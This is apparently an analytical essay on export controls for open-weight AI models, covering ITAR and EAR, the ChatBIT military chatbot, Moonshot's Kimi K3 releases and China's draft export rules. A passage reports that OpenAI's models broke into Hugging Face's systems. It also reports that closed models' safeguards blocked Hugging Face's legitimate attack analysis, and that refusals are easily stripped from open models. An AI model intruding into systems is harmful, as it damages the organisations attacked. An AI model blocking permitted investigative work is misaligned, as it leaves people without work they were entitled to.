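The ITAR probably do not cover the language model for staff work, so its American developer can post the weights, which also removes them from the EAR. A European developer would have less protection, because the same model comes close to Wassenaar's munitions entry for command software. That entry has no public-domain exemption, so a strict licensing office could treat the upload as an unlicensed export.

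The ITAR do cover the seeker's model, so its developer cannot use the EAR exemption. Posting the weights without approval would release technical data to every foreigner with an internet connection. The weights would still not be in the public domain, so an American who downloaded them and emailed them to a friend in Brazil would probably be making another unlicensed export.

If a company sends controlled weights to a foreign customer in March and publishes them in May, the March transfer is still a violation. An American who fine-tunes a model for Chinese military intelligence and then publishes the result also breaks the law, because the law restricts the service as well as the file. Stony Brook warns that sending public information to a country under embargo or sanctions may still require a licence, so posting weights on an open download page is safer than sending a copy directly to such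 a country.

Under a literal reading of the EAR exemption, Anthropic could have escaped the June 2026 order by posting the weights of Fable 5 for everyone. The order covered items subject to the EAR, and the weights would no longer have been subject to the EAR once published. Commerce could have argued that the upload was itself the unlicensed export, and no court has decided that question. Anthropic also could not have taken back the weights after publishing them, though they were restricted under the order for 18 days.

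### ChatBIT

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on an early version of Llama with 13 billion weights. The six researchers came from three institutions, including two under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. Their June 2024 paper describes fine-tuning the model for military conversation and question answering, to help process intelligence and support operational decisions. They wrote that it beat some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether ChatBIT had entered service.

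The researchers used about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Assuming 500 tokens per record, one pass through the data takes:

6 × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ weights × 5 × 10⁷ tokens ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations

One Nvidia H100 running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the fine-tuning in less than three hours. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, called the dataset a drop in the ocean and questioned what the researchers had achieved. She was comparing it with the trillions of tokens in an original training run, which is an unfair comparison because fine-tuning needs far less data. But a dataset of that size could teach the model a format and some vocabulary more easily than a deep knowledge of operations.

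Meta's terms prohibited use for military purposes, warfare, espionage and activities subject to the ITAR, and Meta called the Chinese army's use unauthorised. But the company had no practical way to enforce the terms. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, notes that people can run an open model on their own hardware, where its developer cannot watch for dangerous uses.

Export law did not help either. The published base model was outside the EAR, so it did not count toward the share of US content that BIS uses to decide whether a foreign-made product comes under US jurisdiction. Putting the academy on the Entity List would not have changed this.

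Within days of the report, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use and opened Llama to American national-security agencies and their contractors. Scale AI announced Defense Llama that month.

ChatBIT shows that a foreign army's researchers will use an American open model if it suits them, but it is weak evidence that they gained much. The base model was already old, and nobody outside the project has reported testing the result. According to Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so Chinese researchers now have less need of American ones.

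### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, the Beijing laboratory that the White House accused of distilling American models, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. According to Govrin's *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, it had 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model published to that point. Uren reports that it ranked third on one independent index of model ability, second on another and first on a test of web programming. Moonshot wrote that the model trailed the strongest proprietary ones.

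Few individuals can run a model of this size. Rounded to half a byte each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, so at least 18 chips

That is too much for a hobbyist but well within the means of a ministry, a university or a medium-sized company.

Moonshot released a stronger version, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, but K3 had scored only 33. Much of the skill apparently comes from general programming ability, which no developer wants to remove. The effect of removing data should still last longer than that of teaching a model to refuse, since users can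 quickly strip refusals from an open model. However, a determined user could fine-tune the missing material back in.

US export law did not apply to either release. American jurisdiction over foreign-made weights depended on the 2025 rule, which exempted published models and which BIS has withdrawn. An Entity List designation would restrict what Moonshot buys from American suppliers but would not affect its release of weights.

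Open models are now only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. For hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, and the research group Epoch AI six to seven in October. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show a trend. They also leave out the stronger models that laboratories keep for internal use.

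If open models trail by three to seven months, a control on a closed model can keep a given level of ability from foreign users for about that long. A fixed threshold therefore goes out of date within months, unless officials raise it or foreign developers also hold back. The moving threshold in the 2025 rule was meant to address this.

### After the release

Anthropic could add a new safeguard to Fable 5 for everyone at once because users had no copies of their own. Moonshot could do the same for the copies of K3 it hosts, but it cannot update a copy on someone else's server in Jakarta unless the owner downloads the new version. An owner who wants to keep the flaw that the safeguard fixes has no reason to do that.

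The same permanence protects customers. They lost Fable 5 within hours of an order from Washington but would have kept a downloaded model. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* that the order was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. That fits Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7, an earlier Moonshot model, could find the same vulnerabilities. But those alternatives may not be why Commerce lifted the order, since Anthropic had also made commitments and added a safeguard.

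The Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, advertising it as a model that any business could run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare describes the market's reaction as immediate, but both models must have been in preparation well before the order, so the timing reflects good marketing rather than a response.

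The usage figures are more informative. According to Lawfare, Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. However, OpenRouter attracts people who compare prices and switch easily, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or through a large cloud provider. Requests sent through OpenRouter go to hosted copies, so the figures do not measure how many organisations run the weights themselves. They also do not separate the effect of the June order from that of low prices.

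Hugging Face has given a clearer account of why it chose a downloadable model. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, it first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. Their safeguards blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands and the models could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept its sensitive data in-house. Export rules did not cause the switch, but a US control that made closed models harder to use abroad would give foreign companies another reason to do the same.

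### Policy in Washington

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. Officials would collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if the risks became serious enough. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* acknowledged that rival states could use American models to strengthen their armed forces and intelligence services, "perhaps substantially". It also said that open weights would help cooperation with allies and that restrictions might lead other states to close off parts of the internet.

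The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models, called them geostrategically valuable and left developers to decide whether to release their models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that governments promoting open models have left the risks largely unaddressed.

By the summer of 2026, Chinese developers were producing the strongest open models, and part of the administration had changed its mind about foreign ones. It had threatened sanctions and, according to Lawfare, was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Uren cites an Axios source who said that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. A hosting rule would restrict what Americans may run rather than what leaves the country, so it would not be an export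 control. A broad version could have cut Hugging Face off from the model it needed for its investigation.

Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. In the copy on Microsoft's website (2026), they compare open weights to open-source software, which later generations of American engineers built on. Some signatories have a commercial interest in this view because they sell the chips and servers on which people run open models, but that does not refute their point that a business that can inspect and run its own model depends less on any one supplier. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* makes the stronger claim that policies impeding American open-weight developers would be the greatest single threat to the country's lead in AI.

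Hedlin also wants more American open models, but for safety reasons. If users are going to download a model, he would rather it came from developers who had worked on its safeguards. The argument is persuasive in the case of ordinary users, who keep whatever protections a model has, but weaker for hostile users, who can remove the safeguards or choose a different model.

### Beijing's draft controls

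China's government also had doubts about open releases. In July President Xi Jinping called for openness and cooperation in AI, which many observers took as approval of open releases. Webster (2026) pointed out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi also called for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and concluded in August that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. Reuters had already reported talks between officials and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

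On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export restrictions, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the thresholds. A large model would need an export licence if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

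The first threshold is the number BIS chose in 2025. Kimi K3 exceeds the second. Under the third, a model's status could change within a week, since a few strong releases by other companies could push it out of the top ten.

China would ban the export of some technologies altogether, including models trained on what it classes as core data and AI that writes and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence among the banned technologies. This item is closer to a control on military models than anything on the Wassenaar lists, although it covers agents and not weights as such.

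In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that technology already public through open-source release or academic papers would stay outside the controls. A new open-source release would need a licence, but would get it automatically, more or less on filing. The table compares this with the rescinded American rule as it applied to a company based in the United States.

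| | US rule of January 2025 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from abroad | not restricted | not restricted |
| Weights installed on a foreign customer's servers | licence, with an exception for companies from 18 trusted places | licence |
| Weights on the developer's own servers abroad | exception, with security conditions | automatic licence possible |
| First public release of weights | no licence | automatic licence |
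| Weights already published | outside the rule | outside the rule |

An automatic licence is a small burden on a developer as long as officials keep granting it. But it gives the government advance notice of a release and a procedure that officials could tighten without writing a new rule. The United States has nothing comparable for open releases.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement, while the public could comment on the rest of the scheme until 15 November. A week later MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster also named DeepSeek, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published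 K3.1 Pro's weights less than three weeks after the duty began, so the interim rule evidently did not stop large releases. Registration records the transfer and does not require approval.

### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that everyone must pass through and a government can watch. For a model like K3, this approach gives quite different results at each stage of the model's life.

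Training is the most promising stage to control, because it takes thousands of chips that few companies make. A government that limits access to those chips can slow a rival's next model, whether or not the developer plans to publish it. But in April 2026 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China still buys large volumes of advanced chips lawfully and gets around the controls by renting computing power in the cloud. BIS aimed its November rule on remote access at these cloud rentals.

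Chip controls do much less to stop someone from running a finished model. Holding K3 takes 18 chips, about 2 per cent of the roughly 760 at which the November rule begins to require a licence. Serving millions of users takes far more chips, so the controls can still limit a large commercial service, but they would hardly limit a military staff office.

Controls on people still have some effect after a model's weights are published. A foreign army may lack the skill to turn an open model into something useful, and American engineers who supply that skill remain subject to the ITAR and § 744.6. The researchers who built ChatBIT, however, did not need such help.

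An article in Just Security argues that China's progress with open-weight models has exposed the limits of a strategy based on chokepoints. This is a strong objection to hopes of keeping a permanent lead, but it matters less to an official who wants to give software companies six months to fix the flaws that a new model can find.

Refusing permission to release model weights is only effective before release, while the developer alone has them. Current US law does not require that permission for general models. Controlling only closed models can even make matters worse by giving developers a reason to publish. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described publication as an "escape hatch" from the 2025 rule for developers abroad.

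### The case for each side

The best argument for restricting release is that nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published. A developer can test a model for months and still miss something that users find in a week. The developer also suffers little of the harm if a stranger uses the model in an attack. Uren expects that open models will soon be capable of the kind of intrusion that OpenAI's models carried out against Hugging Face. Delaying release by a few months could let defenders use the strongest models first, as Anthropic intended with Mythos 5 and its selected partners.

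A rule restricting the publication of model weights should depend on dangerous abilities found in testing and cover only models that exceed what people can already download. Otherwise it would stop a university from publishing a translation model or an American company from publishing a model weaker than K3.1 Pro.

The best argument for leaving release unrestricted is that a national rule binds only that nation's developers. If BIS had forbidden Amazon to publish Ergo, a foreign army would have lost nothing, since it could have downloaded K3.1 Pro, which was about three months ahead. American researchers would have lost a model they could study, and foreign customers would have had another reason to build on Chinese models. An article in Just Security predicts that export controls on open models would be porous and favors choosing how to release each model according to its risks. *Beyond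 the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers in which developers earn more openness by demonstrating safety.

The argument from foreign alternatives would be much weaker if China began refusing some of its automatic licences while the United States controlled its own developers. Both governments worry about AI that can attack infrastructure, and in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. They could later use these to compare release rules. Neither has yet offered to hold back a model if the other does the same.

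For now, the argument for free release is the stronger one for any model that existing open weights already match. It fails for a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has, because blocking its release would significantly delay others from getting that ability. The developer would be the first to know it had such a model, and no US export rule would require it to tell the government before publishing the weights.
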